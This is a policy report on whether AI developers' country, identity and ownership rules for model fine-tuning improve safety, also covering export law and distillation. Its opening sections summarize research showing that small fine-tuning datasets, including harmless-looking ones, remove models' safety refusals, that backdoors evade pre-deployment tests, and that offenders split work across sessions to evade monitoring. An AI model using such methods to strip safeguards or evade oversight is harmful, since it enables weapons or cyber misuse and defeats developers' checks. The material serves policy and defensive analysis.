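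The researchers then gave each model 60 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible). Their most effective method scored close to 1 on every model. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but this didn't stop the attack. Google's service did not screen it. Three of the four OpenAI models that the team checked for side effects kept their general knowledge. In further tests on two small downloadable models, as few as ten harmful examples removed almost all refusals.

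These scores show that the models began to comply, but not that their answers would have worked. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, assessed whether each answer was specific and convincing, which is easier than checking whether the instructions were correct. The danger also depends on how much dangerous information a model can provide, and a small model like Claude 3 Haiku can provide less than a frontier model.

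The study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the service that OpenAI put behind its ID check, because Murphy and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. A malicious RFT customer could in principle write a grader that rewards harmful answers, but the study didn't test this. However, OpenAI required no ID check for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, and the researchers used that method to break the safeguards of two larger models in the same family.

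OpenAI's filters stop some attacks. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects an entire training job if it flags a single example as harmful, and that it blocked the researchers' early attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But attackers may not need openly harmful examples. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes a method that uses only ten harmless-looking ones.

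An attacker can also avoid the developers' services by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and training it on their own computer, where a country rule can't stop them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which measures what such models can do without their safeguards, includes just 51 harmful training requests for this purpose.

### What identification adds, and what exclusion adds

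A $50 attack is cheap to repeat, and this is where identifying customers helps. Suppose a filter catches nine out of ten malicious training jobs. An attacker who opens a new account after each rejection and tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one job through, if the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the developer bans the attacker after the first rejected job, and the ban lasts, the chance stays at 10%. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person helps such a ban last, whatever the customer's nationality.

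Some banned users try to return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to flood social media with political comments, and apparently tried several times to regain access after a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. Both cases involved ordinary use rather than fine-tuning. A country rule wouldn't have excluded either offender, because OpenAI supports the Philippines and Anthropic supports Bangladesh.

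Identifying customers may also deter them from training dangerous models, because the developer can report them to the police if they do.

But some offenders get around identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that lured people to a copy of a real verification website, had them complete a genuine identity check, and then took over the verified session. Others don't need their own accounts. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political organizations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to its account. An identity check would have led to the keys' owners, who had done nothing wrong.

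Excluding countries goes further than identifying users, because it refuses people before they have done anything. This improves safety only if offenders are more common in the excluded countries and the rule keeps them out. Exclusion may help where identification is a weak deterrent. An American developer can report a fraudster in France to the French police, but it can expect little help from the Russian police, especially against someone working for the Russian state. Identification is also a weaker deterrent for government agents, because their government can issue them genuine passports in false names.

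### Where the known offenders were

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have stopped. The cases below involve misuse of models without fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about who would misuse fine-tuning.

Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably originated in China. The others included a scam that probably came from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and influence campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of offenders, according to the autumn edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

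The pattern was similar in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia, along with cases from China and Russia. One of the Cambodian scams involved an API customer as well as ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI blocks access from there. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports a ban on accounts originating in Russia, another blocked country.

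The table gives a rough count, by country, of 36 cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It assigns each case to the country where the offender worked or the country whose government or company was behind the activity. It leaves out fraud and distillation cases.

| Kind of misuse | Countries Anthropic excludes | Countries Anthropic supports | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 2 (China, Russia) | 0 | 4 (French or Russian speakers) |
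| Influence campaigns | 3 (Russia 2, Iran 1) | 5 (Bangladesh, France, Kenya, Turkey, United Arab Emirates) | 1 (Iranian exile group) |
| Surveillance | 9 (China 4, Iran 4, Mali 1) | 1 (apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company) | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 (China 3, Russia 2, Yemen 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 5 (countries withheld) | 0 | 0 |

Excluded countries account for 25 of the 36 cases, including every case in weapons and biology, where misuse could do the most damage, but most of the influence campaigns came from supported countries. The result depends on whose country list we use. OpenAI supports Yemen and Mali, so its rule wouldn't have excluded the Yemeni group that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, or the consultant who built a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service.

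The 25 cases also show how offenders get past a country rule. In one of the biology cases, a platform gave dozens of researchers in excluded countries access to Claude by routing their requests through the United States. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under different identities.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

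About 70% of the offenders in the table are in excluded countries, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share among all offenders. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are also a tiny fraction of its enforcement, since it bans millions of accounts. A Chinese weapons laboratory is more likely to appear in such a report than another credit card scam.

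The results also depend on where investigators look. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Partners who track foreign governments will mostly pass on tips about foreign governments. In one search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered only activity associated with those states, it could not have found projects from other countries.

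An offender's location is also sometimes a guess. OpenAI attributed several groups to China partly because they wrote in Chinese and, in some cases, worked during Chinese business hours. These clues are reasonable, but they can't always distinguish someone in Shanghai from a Chinese speaker in Singapore, which is in the same time zone.

Even a complete list of offenders wouldn't give a rate without the number of harmless users in each country. Suppose 40 out of 100 offenders are in China. If 40% of all users are also there, Chinese users are no more likely to offend than anyone else. If only 4% are, they are 16 times as likely:

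(40 ÷ 4) ÷ (60 ÷ 96) = 16

A developer may not know this share for a country it blocks, because users there hide their location.

Blocking a country also distorts the figures. Many ordinary users there give up while determined offenders get around the block, so the remaining users may include a higher share of offenders than applicants would if the country were supported. But the published cases can't show how many offenders the rule deterred, because those who give up never appear in the reports.

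### A worked example

Nobody has published real rates of harmful intent among applicants, so this example uses invented ones to show what a country rule might achieve. Suppose 100,000 organizations apply to fine-tune a model and 100 of them mean harm. Suppose also that 5,000 of the applicants come from excluded countries and are five times as likely as the others to mean harm.

Let *p* be the share of offenders among applicants from supported countries. Then:

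95,000 × *p* + 5,000 × 5*p* = 100

This gives *p* = 1/1,200, or about 0.08%. The share of offenders is five times as high in the excluded countries, about 0.42%, or roughly 21 of 5,000 applicants.

A perfect country gate stops all 21 offenders from excluded countries, but it also refuses the 4,979 harmless applicants from those countries. It doesn't affect the other 79 offenders, who come from supported countries. If half of the 21 get in by another route, such as a foreign subsidiary or a reseller, the gate stops about 10 offenders and refuses about 480 harmless applicants for each one, assuming the harmless applicants don't also get around it.

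The next table changes the assumption about how common offenders are in excluded countries. Every row except the third assumes that nobody gets around the gate.

| How likely applicants from excluded countries are to mean harm | Offenders stopped, out of 100 | Harmless applicants refused per offender stopped |
|---|---|---|
| As likely as others | 5 | 999 |
| 5 times as likely | 21 | 239 |
| 5 times as likely, but half get in another way | 10 | 478 |
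| 19 times as likely | 50 | 99 |

With these numbers, an error-free nationality check would stop half of all applicants who intend harm only if applicants from excluded countries were 19 times as likely as others to intend it. Even then, 99% of the applicants it refused would be harmless.

The gate could still be worthwhile, because one offender can do far more harm than one refusal. Suppose a refusal costs a harmless applicant $1,000. Refusing 4,979 of them costs about $5 million. If the gate stops 21 offenders, it is worth that cost if they would each have done more than about $237,000 of damage. If half of the offenders get in anyway, the threshold doubles to about $474,000. A typical spammer wouldn't do that much damage, but a successful attack on a hospital network easily could.

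The value of excluding countries depends mostly on how much harm the blocked offenders would have done, and on whether the checks block the most dangerous ones.

### State pressure and well-resourced offenders

The best argument for a country gate is that one offender could do far more harm than the average. Suppose one of the 21 offenders in excluded countries works for a state weapons programme and could do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary offenders. If an ordinary offender could do one unit of harm, the 100 offenders together could do 1,099 units. A perfect gate would prevent 1,020 of these units, or 93%, by refusing 5% of applicants.

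A government can also order a firm to cooperate, which was Anthropic's main reason for its ownership rule. A check on past conduct would not reveal this risk, because a firm can have a clean record until it receives the order, whereas a country rule applies beforehand.

The published cases somewhat support this argument. One of the groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as ordinary Americans online and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They appear to have been paid for this, so the case is evidence of close ties between companies and the state rather than of legal compulsion.

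Some people do harmful work without knowing it, so asking about their intentions wouldn't reveal the harm. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An honest scientist in such a programme could pass any check on intended use, but a rule about the institution or its country would exclude her.

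A country rule can also justify a ban when the conduct is ambiguous. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, work that might lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because they target known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, so it didn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. The same rules would also let it ban a scientist who was developing a painkiller.

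The argument is weaker if the most dangerous offenders are also the best at getting in. Suppose the weapons programme in the example always finds another route, and half of the other 20 offenders do too. The gate then prevents only 10 of the 1,099 units of harm, or about 1%, and still refuses 4,979 harmless applicants.

Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its access controls. But most of its users never faced an identity check, whereas OpenAI required a physical ID for RFT and could also ask for a selfie. These checks are harder to get around than a location block. There is no public evidence on whether state-backed groups tried to evade them, or how many succeeded.

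Excluded governments might not need OpenAI or Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had described a large programme of online harassment and propaganda. According to OpenAI, the programme relied especially on Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. A government with capable open-weight models can fine-tune them in private, so excluding it from an American service prevents harm only to the extent that the American model is better for the job.

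### Checks on data, models and intended use

The alternatives to a country rule are checks on what customers do or plan to do. In the invented example, suppose a check on training data wrongly rejects 5% of harmless applicants from every country. It refuses 4,995 of them:

0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

This is about as many as the country gate refuses. The data check stops more offenders than even a perfect country gate if it catches more than 21 of the 100.

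A country gate adds less when combined with a data check. If the data check catches half of the offenders in every country, a perfect country gate stops only about 10 more and refuses about 4,730 harmless applicants who passed the data check.

These figures count every offender equally, which makes the data check look more effective than it is. It will mostly catch careless attackers. Skilled ones can disguise their examples, as Murphy and colleagues did successfully with OpenAI and Amazon. A stricter filter would catch more of them, but it would also reject more legitimate data, such as a hospital's training examples that describe overdoses or a security company's that contain malicious code.

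Tests on the finished model, like those OpenAI runs before deployment, catch some of what a data filter misses. They measure the model's behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the customer disguised the training data or weakened the safeguards by accident. Their main weakness is backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a request contains a hidden trigger. A test without the trigger may find nothing wrong. Murphy and colleagues found that backdoors could make some attacks more harmful as well as harder to detect.

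A developer that hosts the model can keep monitoring requests after the tests, but a single request may not reveal much. OpenAI notes that a lot of malicious activity consists of translating text, modifying code or building a website, which are harmless in most contexts, so it looks for patterns across many requests. Some offenders anticipate this. The Yemeni group, for example, split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan.

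Even so, conduct can help identify the most dangerous users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The clearest sign of high risk was using Claude to move between computers inside a network the attacker had already broken into. The 54 offenders who did this had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. An attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. Part of the link between conduct and risk exists because Anthropic's scoring method counts some of the same behaviour.

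In a check on intended use, the provider asks what the customer plans to do before giving access. The provider can then let a security company study malware that an ordinary customer shouldn't have. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program. It also concluded from its biology cases that it should offer its most powerful biological tools only to approved users. OpenAI can also ask about intended use when it checks a business. Both programmes cover access to models in general, not fine-tuning specifically.

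Customers can lie about their plans. A Chinese weapons developer told Claude that it was an American defence manufacturer. Other claims are hard to check, such as a Russian buyer's statement that one order of magnetic sensors was for civilian biomedical work. The buyer probably supplied government and defence customers. A check on intended use is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the customer's claims. A developer can confirm that a university laboratory exists and that an applicant works there, but a researcher working alone has less evidence to offer. Relying on such evidence may also make nationality matter again, since an American developer can verify a laboratory in Boston more easily than one in Wuhan.

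The table compares these checks for fine-tuning.

| Check | Deliberate misuse | Accidental damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or ownership rule | Stops offenders only if the rule covers them | No help | Subsidiaries, resellers and false identities |
| Identity check with no country rule | Deters some offenders and makes bans last longer | No help | Stolen identities and API keys |
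| Screening training data | Catches openly harmful examples | May catch some | Harmless-looking examples |
| Testing the finished model | Catches most changes that the tests cover | Catches many | Backdoors |
| Monitoring use | Catches repeated or obvious misuse | May catch some | Work split across sessions or accounts |
| Reviewing intended use | Stops applicants whose story fails the check | No help | False but plausible stories |

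Identifying customers strengthens several of the other checks. It limits how often an attacker can try again to get data past a filter, and it can help the developer link suspicious sessions on different accounts to the same person. A country rule doesn't strengthen the other checks in this way, but the developer doesn't have to run them on the customers it refuses.

Murphy and colleagues recommend a precaution that doesn't depend on knowing the customer. Before offering a model for fine-tuning, a developer should assume that somebody will remove all its safeguards, and show that the model still couldn't be used to cause severe harm. OpenAI's practice of offering only older models for fine-tuning may have limited the danger, whatever the company's reasons for it. An attacker who passed every identity check and disguised the dataset would still get only an older model's capabilities.

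## Does the gating carry out United States export policy?

Cuba, Iran and North Korea are under US embargoes broad enough to cover AI services. About 130 million people live in these three countries, or 7% of the 1.76 billion who live in countries that both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude. The two companies go further than US law requires by excluding most of the others, including everyone in China.

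### Sanctions and the two country lists

The Treasury Department runs most US sanctions. Under an embargo, Americans need a licence to sell almost any service to the target country. Narrower sanctions block named people, companies or government bodies and leave everyone else in the country free to trade. The table shows the sanctions as they stood at the start of 2026. Treasury can change them or license exceptions at any time.

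| US sanctions | Places the developers exclude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Cuba, Iran, North Korea | About 130 million |
| Ban on some business services, plus many blocked companies and people | Russia | About 144 million |
| Named people, companies or government bodies only | Belarus, China, Syria, Venezuela | About 1.49 billion |
| Named people, companies or government bodies only | The 13 further countries on Anthropic's list, such as Ethiopia | About 520 million |

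The United States also embargoes Crimea and the parts of eastern Ukraine that Russia calls the Donetsk and Luhansk republics, which probably explains why OpenAI offers its services in Ukraine with exceptions.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, United States sanctions on Russia extend to certain "cloud-based services". The sanctions target software for managing businesses and designing products, so they might cover a model that a Russian factory had fine-tuned to design parts, but they don't obviously cover a student's chatbot.

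A developer's list of excluded countries can also outlast the sanctions behind it. The United States ended its Syria sanctions programme on June 30, 2025, though it kept some export controls. OpenAI still excluded Syria a year later.

Developers have a practical reason to exclude a whole country when the law names only some of its people. Treasury can fine a company for serving a blocked customer even if the company didn't know the customer was blocked, and a small market may not be worth the cost of checking everyone. This explanation fits Belarus better than China, whose market is very large. Chinese law is a better explanation for China, since it requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. But it can't explain why Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies in Singapore or Berlin.

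Anthropic's longer list of 21 excluded countries resembles a different American list, the Commerce Department's Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Most of the 21 are in that group, but so are Iraq and Lebanon, which Anthropic supports.

OpenAI's document test has little to do with sanctions on named parties. Persona separately screens new users against sanctions lists, which does much more to enforce those sanctions.

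### Chips

Export controls are separate from sanctions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Since October 2022 it has used this power mainly to keep advanced AI chips away from China.

The chip rules include an ownership test. A company needs a licence to send the most advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The test therefore covers a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen. Anthropic's ownership rule applies much the same idea to models, which is the closest match between a developer's gate and US export law.

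The United States has sometimes loosened its policy on these chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell some chips to China, although applicants had to identify remote users with links to certain countries. On May 31, Commerce moved to close a gap in its rules that may have let companies send even the best chips to Chinese firms outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) noted that Commerce had created the gap about a year earlier.

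A company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or a D:5 country. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

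The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed that also reflects the precision of the arithmetic. It can apply to several linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

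The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for social media users. ByteDance could therefore keep using rented chips for TikTok's recommendations, but the licence requirement would apply if it used thousands of them to train a language model.

### Model weights

The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for chips that treated groups of countries differently, and it put some model weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, unless anyone could download them.

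The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the earlier rule, including its control on weights.

Even if the control had been in force, it would have had little effect on customers who fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, because they never receive its weights. It would have mattered more to a developer that wanted to store its weights in a data centre abroad.

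### Named companies and the Singapore sales

The US government keeps several lists of foreign companies, and being on one of them doesn't always stop a company from buying American technology.

| List | What it restricts | Effect on access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's list of blocked people and companies | Almost all dealings with them and with companies they own 50% or more | Prohibits access |
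| Commerce's Entity List | Exports of goods, software and technology to listed companies without a licence | Usually none, if use over the internet isn't an export |
| The Pentagon's 1260H list | The Pentagon's own purchases | None |

The 1260H list, which includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, limits what the Pentagon may buy. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has generally been barred from contracting with listed companies, and from June 30, 2027, it also may not buy their products through other suppliers, with some exceptions. DLA Piper (2026) discusses the list alongside other procurement rules for government contractors. The list doesn't prohibit an American company from selling to a listed one, even if the American company works for the Pentagon, as Microsoft does.

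OpenAI and Google could lawfully supply the three groups' Singapore units because the United States doesn't embargo Singapore, the Pentagon's list doesn't restrict sales, and export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet. The chip rules would have covered the same units if they had tried to buy advanced chips. According to Constantin, the sales rattled Washington because they were legal.

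### Two rules with a 50% line

On September 29, 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, Commerce issued the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to any firm in which they own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Before that, a listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list.

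The two thresholds look alike but catch different companies.

| | Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owners that count | Companies on certain US government lists | People and organizations in unsupported regions |
| Threshold | 50% or more | A majority stake, or control |
| Consequence | The firm needs a licence to receive controlled items | The firm can't use Claude |

A joint venture in which a listed Chinese company owns exactly half falls under the Affiliates Rule but not under Anthropic's majority test. Much more often, Anthropic bars a company that the rule doesn't cover, because most Chinese companies aren't on any US list and Anthropic bars all their subsidiaries abroad anyway.

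The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, argued that even the government's narrower rule was too broad and could curtail legitimate trade and make American companies less competitive (SIA, 2025). Suppliers also faced the problem of finding out who owned each customer, as Anthropic does under its own rule.

Commerce suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026 unless the agency extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It is unclear whether the agency did. If not, the rule has applied again since November 10. Anthropic kept enforcing its own ownership test on Chinese customers for a year while the government's was suspended.

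### When nationality matters in export law

Unlike these rules, the deemed-export rule depends on an individual's nationality. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. The regulation, as quoted in the Harvard Law Review, defines that country as the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency".

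This differs from all three of the developers' tests. A Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Germany counts as German. A Chinese citizen with a US green card isn't a foreign person, so the rule doesn't apply to her. A Russian with a temporary visa for New Zealand still counts as Russian, although he could pass OpenAI's location and document tests there.

In June 2026 Commerce used this idea to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order was broader than the deemed-export rule usually is, because it treated a permanent resident of Germany the same as someone in Moscow. Commerce's letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia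 and Venezuela, but it applied to foreign nationals from every country.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

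Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), on June 26 it let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it lifted the restrictions on both models four days later, after a national security review. The first step replaced a rule about nationality with a list of trusted organizations, so a foreign employee of a listed organization could use the model when an American outside those organizations couldn't.

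### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Most of the legal debate over the order was about whether sending a prompt and receiving an answer is an export. If it isn't, Commerce can't use ordinary export controls to decide who may do it.

Harvard Law Review argues that the deemed-export rule probably doesn't cover access to a hosted model. The rule applies only to the "release" of technology or source code, and the user of a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes software in its machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

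Commerce's best reply is that if a company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation, then access to the answers gives away some of the technology. But the law on machine-readable software counts against this reply too, since it doesn't treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release.

Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. That theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if the model's filters couldn't stop such answers.

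Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, and the question remains open.

### Which rules reach fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on its developer's servers is legally similar to prompting it, because the customer sends data over the internet and the weights stay on the servers. If prompting a hosted model isn't an export, fine-tuning it probably isn't either.

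Some American laws, including embargoes and Treasury sanctions on blocked people and companies, cover services as well as exports. The Commerce Department also prohibits Americans from knowingly supporting work on weapons of mass destruction, or military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, without a licence. OpenAI would break that rule if it fine-tuned a model for a customer it knew to be a Chinese military intelligence agency, but not if the customer was an apparently ordinary software company that had hidden the same purpose.

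The November 2026 chip rule is harder to apply. A Chinese company that rents more than about 760 H100s abroad to fine-tune an open-weight model clearly comes within its terms. A company that uses a hosted OpenAI model doesn't rent any chips, but the rule also covers "indirect" access to computing power. If running a model for a customer counts, large buyers would easily exceed the threshold. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. A year's use of 760 of them would cost:

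760 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $13.3 million

ByteDance spends roughly 75 times that with Microsoft each year, although some of it pays for other cloud services. On this reading, Microsoft could need a licence for the data centres abroad that serve ByteDance. But the rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips to train advanced models, which suggests Commerce was thinking of rented computing power rather than finished models. A single small fine-tuning job would fall far below the threshold on either reading.

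Congress may settle the wider question with the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

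The bill's supporters mostly talk about chips, but its wording covers any item under US export jurisdiction. That includes software and technology, so the bill would probably let Commerce require a licence for foreigners to use or fine-tune a hosted model. It wouldn't restrict anything until Commerce wrote the regulations.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would do less. Introduced in June 2026, it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

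| US measure | Status | Fine-tuning on a developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes and sanctions on named parties | In force, subject to changes in each programme | Covered |
| Ban on knowingly supporting weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence | In force | Covered if the developer knows |
| November 2026 chip rule | In force | Unclear for very large customers, otherwise not covered |
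| Control on model weights | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Not covered |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended until November 9, 2026, unless extended | Not covered unless such use counts as an export |
| June 2026 order on two Claude models | Lifted | No practical effect, since Anthropic didn't sell fine-tuning of them |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not by the Senate | Commerce could probably restrict it |

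### The argument that developers fill a gap

The argument for private gating starts from an inconsistency in the law. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen can't buy the best American chips without a licence, and since November it can't rent a large number of them abroad unless the data centre has a licence. But it can buy the output of a frontier model that ran on those chips. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), FDD Action's endorsement of the bill, calls remote access a dangerous loophole because it lets adversaries use technology they can't physically acquire. Anthropic's ownership rule closes part of this gap for Claude without new legislation.

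A developer can also act before the government knows there is a problem. The ban on supporting military intelligence applies only when the developer knows what the customer is doing, but an ownership rule excludes the customer even if the developer does not know.

Identity checks might also make future government orders less disruptive. When the June order arrived, Anthropic cut off Americans as well. A developer that had already recorded its customers' nationality could have kept serving the Americans, but it would have to collect far more personal data. Greenberg Traurig points out that the problem extends to business customers. A company that builds a model into its own software might also have to sort its employees and contractors by nationality.

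### The argument that developers make foreign policy

The main objection is that developers set different rules where export policy leaves a gap. Anthropic bars Tencent, for example, but its American competitors have sold to Tencent. If the United States wanted to keep frontier models from Tencent, Anthropic's rule alone would not achieve it, because Tencent loses only the advantage Claude has over the models it can still buy.

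Private rules can also conflict with government policy. The US government eased some chip sales to China in January 2026 and suspended the Affiliates Rule to keep a trade truce, but neither decision changed Anthropic's rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the country was also committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business. A Kenyan payments company with an Ethiopian owner looks like the kind of customer that policy is meant to win, but Anthropic's rule excludes it.

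Reddie warns that developers are becoming "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology, although their commercial incentives don't necessarily match public goals. Developers also offer customers fewer safeguards than the government does. An exporter can apply to Commerce for a licence, and Commerce can approve a harmless sale to a company that its general rule would exclude. Anthropic has published no similar way for customers refused under its regional policy to apply for an exception, although when it objected to the June order, it said that the government's power to block models should come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

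The gap-filling argument is convincing as a temporary reason to exclude state-linked companies that could use a model for military work. It is much weaker as a reason to bar every majority Chinese-owned company, because Congress has considered the question but not yet passed a law, and the government's rules on named companies are narrower.

US export policy hardly supports OpenAI's document test. The test could admit a Chinese group's subsidiary, although US chip controls apply to the subsidiary because of its parent. It could also refuse a Chinese student in Singapore, though those controls don't prevent the student from buying a computer.

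### China's own proposed limits

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had held meetings with large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026), which summarized the report, officials discussed both closed and open models. They also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and setting new limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

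Officials had not made a decision and were still discussing the scope of the rules, which might apply only to future models, according to The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (2026).

Limits on open models would matter most for fine-tuning. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a customer whom OpenAI or Anthropic refuses can download one and train it without showing an ID. Beijing couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded, but if it stopped its companies from publishing new ones, this alternative would gradually fall behind the frontier.

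## Does the gating protect the developers' business?

American developers may also refuse Chinese customers because some are competitors. A competitor can buy a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper model of its own. If fear of this copying explains the country rules, the rules should be strictest for the models most worth copying and should exclude competitors wherever they are based.

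### What a copier saves

A rival that copies this way still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. But it saves much of the money it would otherwise spend on failed experiments and experts to find out what good answers look like.

The answers themselves are cheap. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that three Chinese developers collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in late 2025, cost $25 per million tokens of output. At that price, even the higher estimate comes to only $10 million:

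400,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $10 million

CNAS estimates that a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and argues that a developer loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from the competitor's API fees.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gain from distillation. To measure the gain, a researcher would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS mentions limited tests by the research group Epoch AI, in which distillation improved a model's scores on particular benchmarks. It also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

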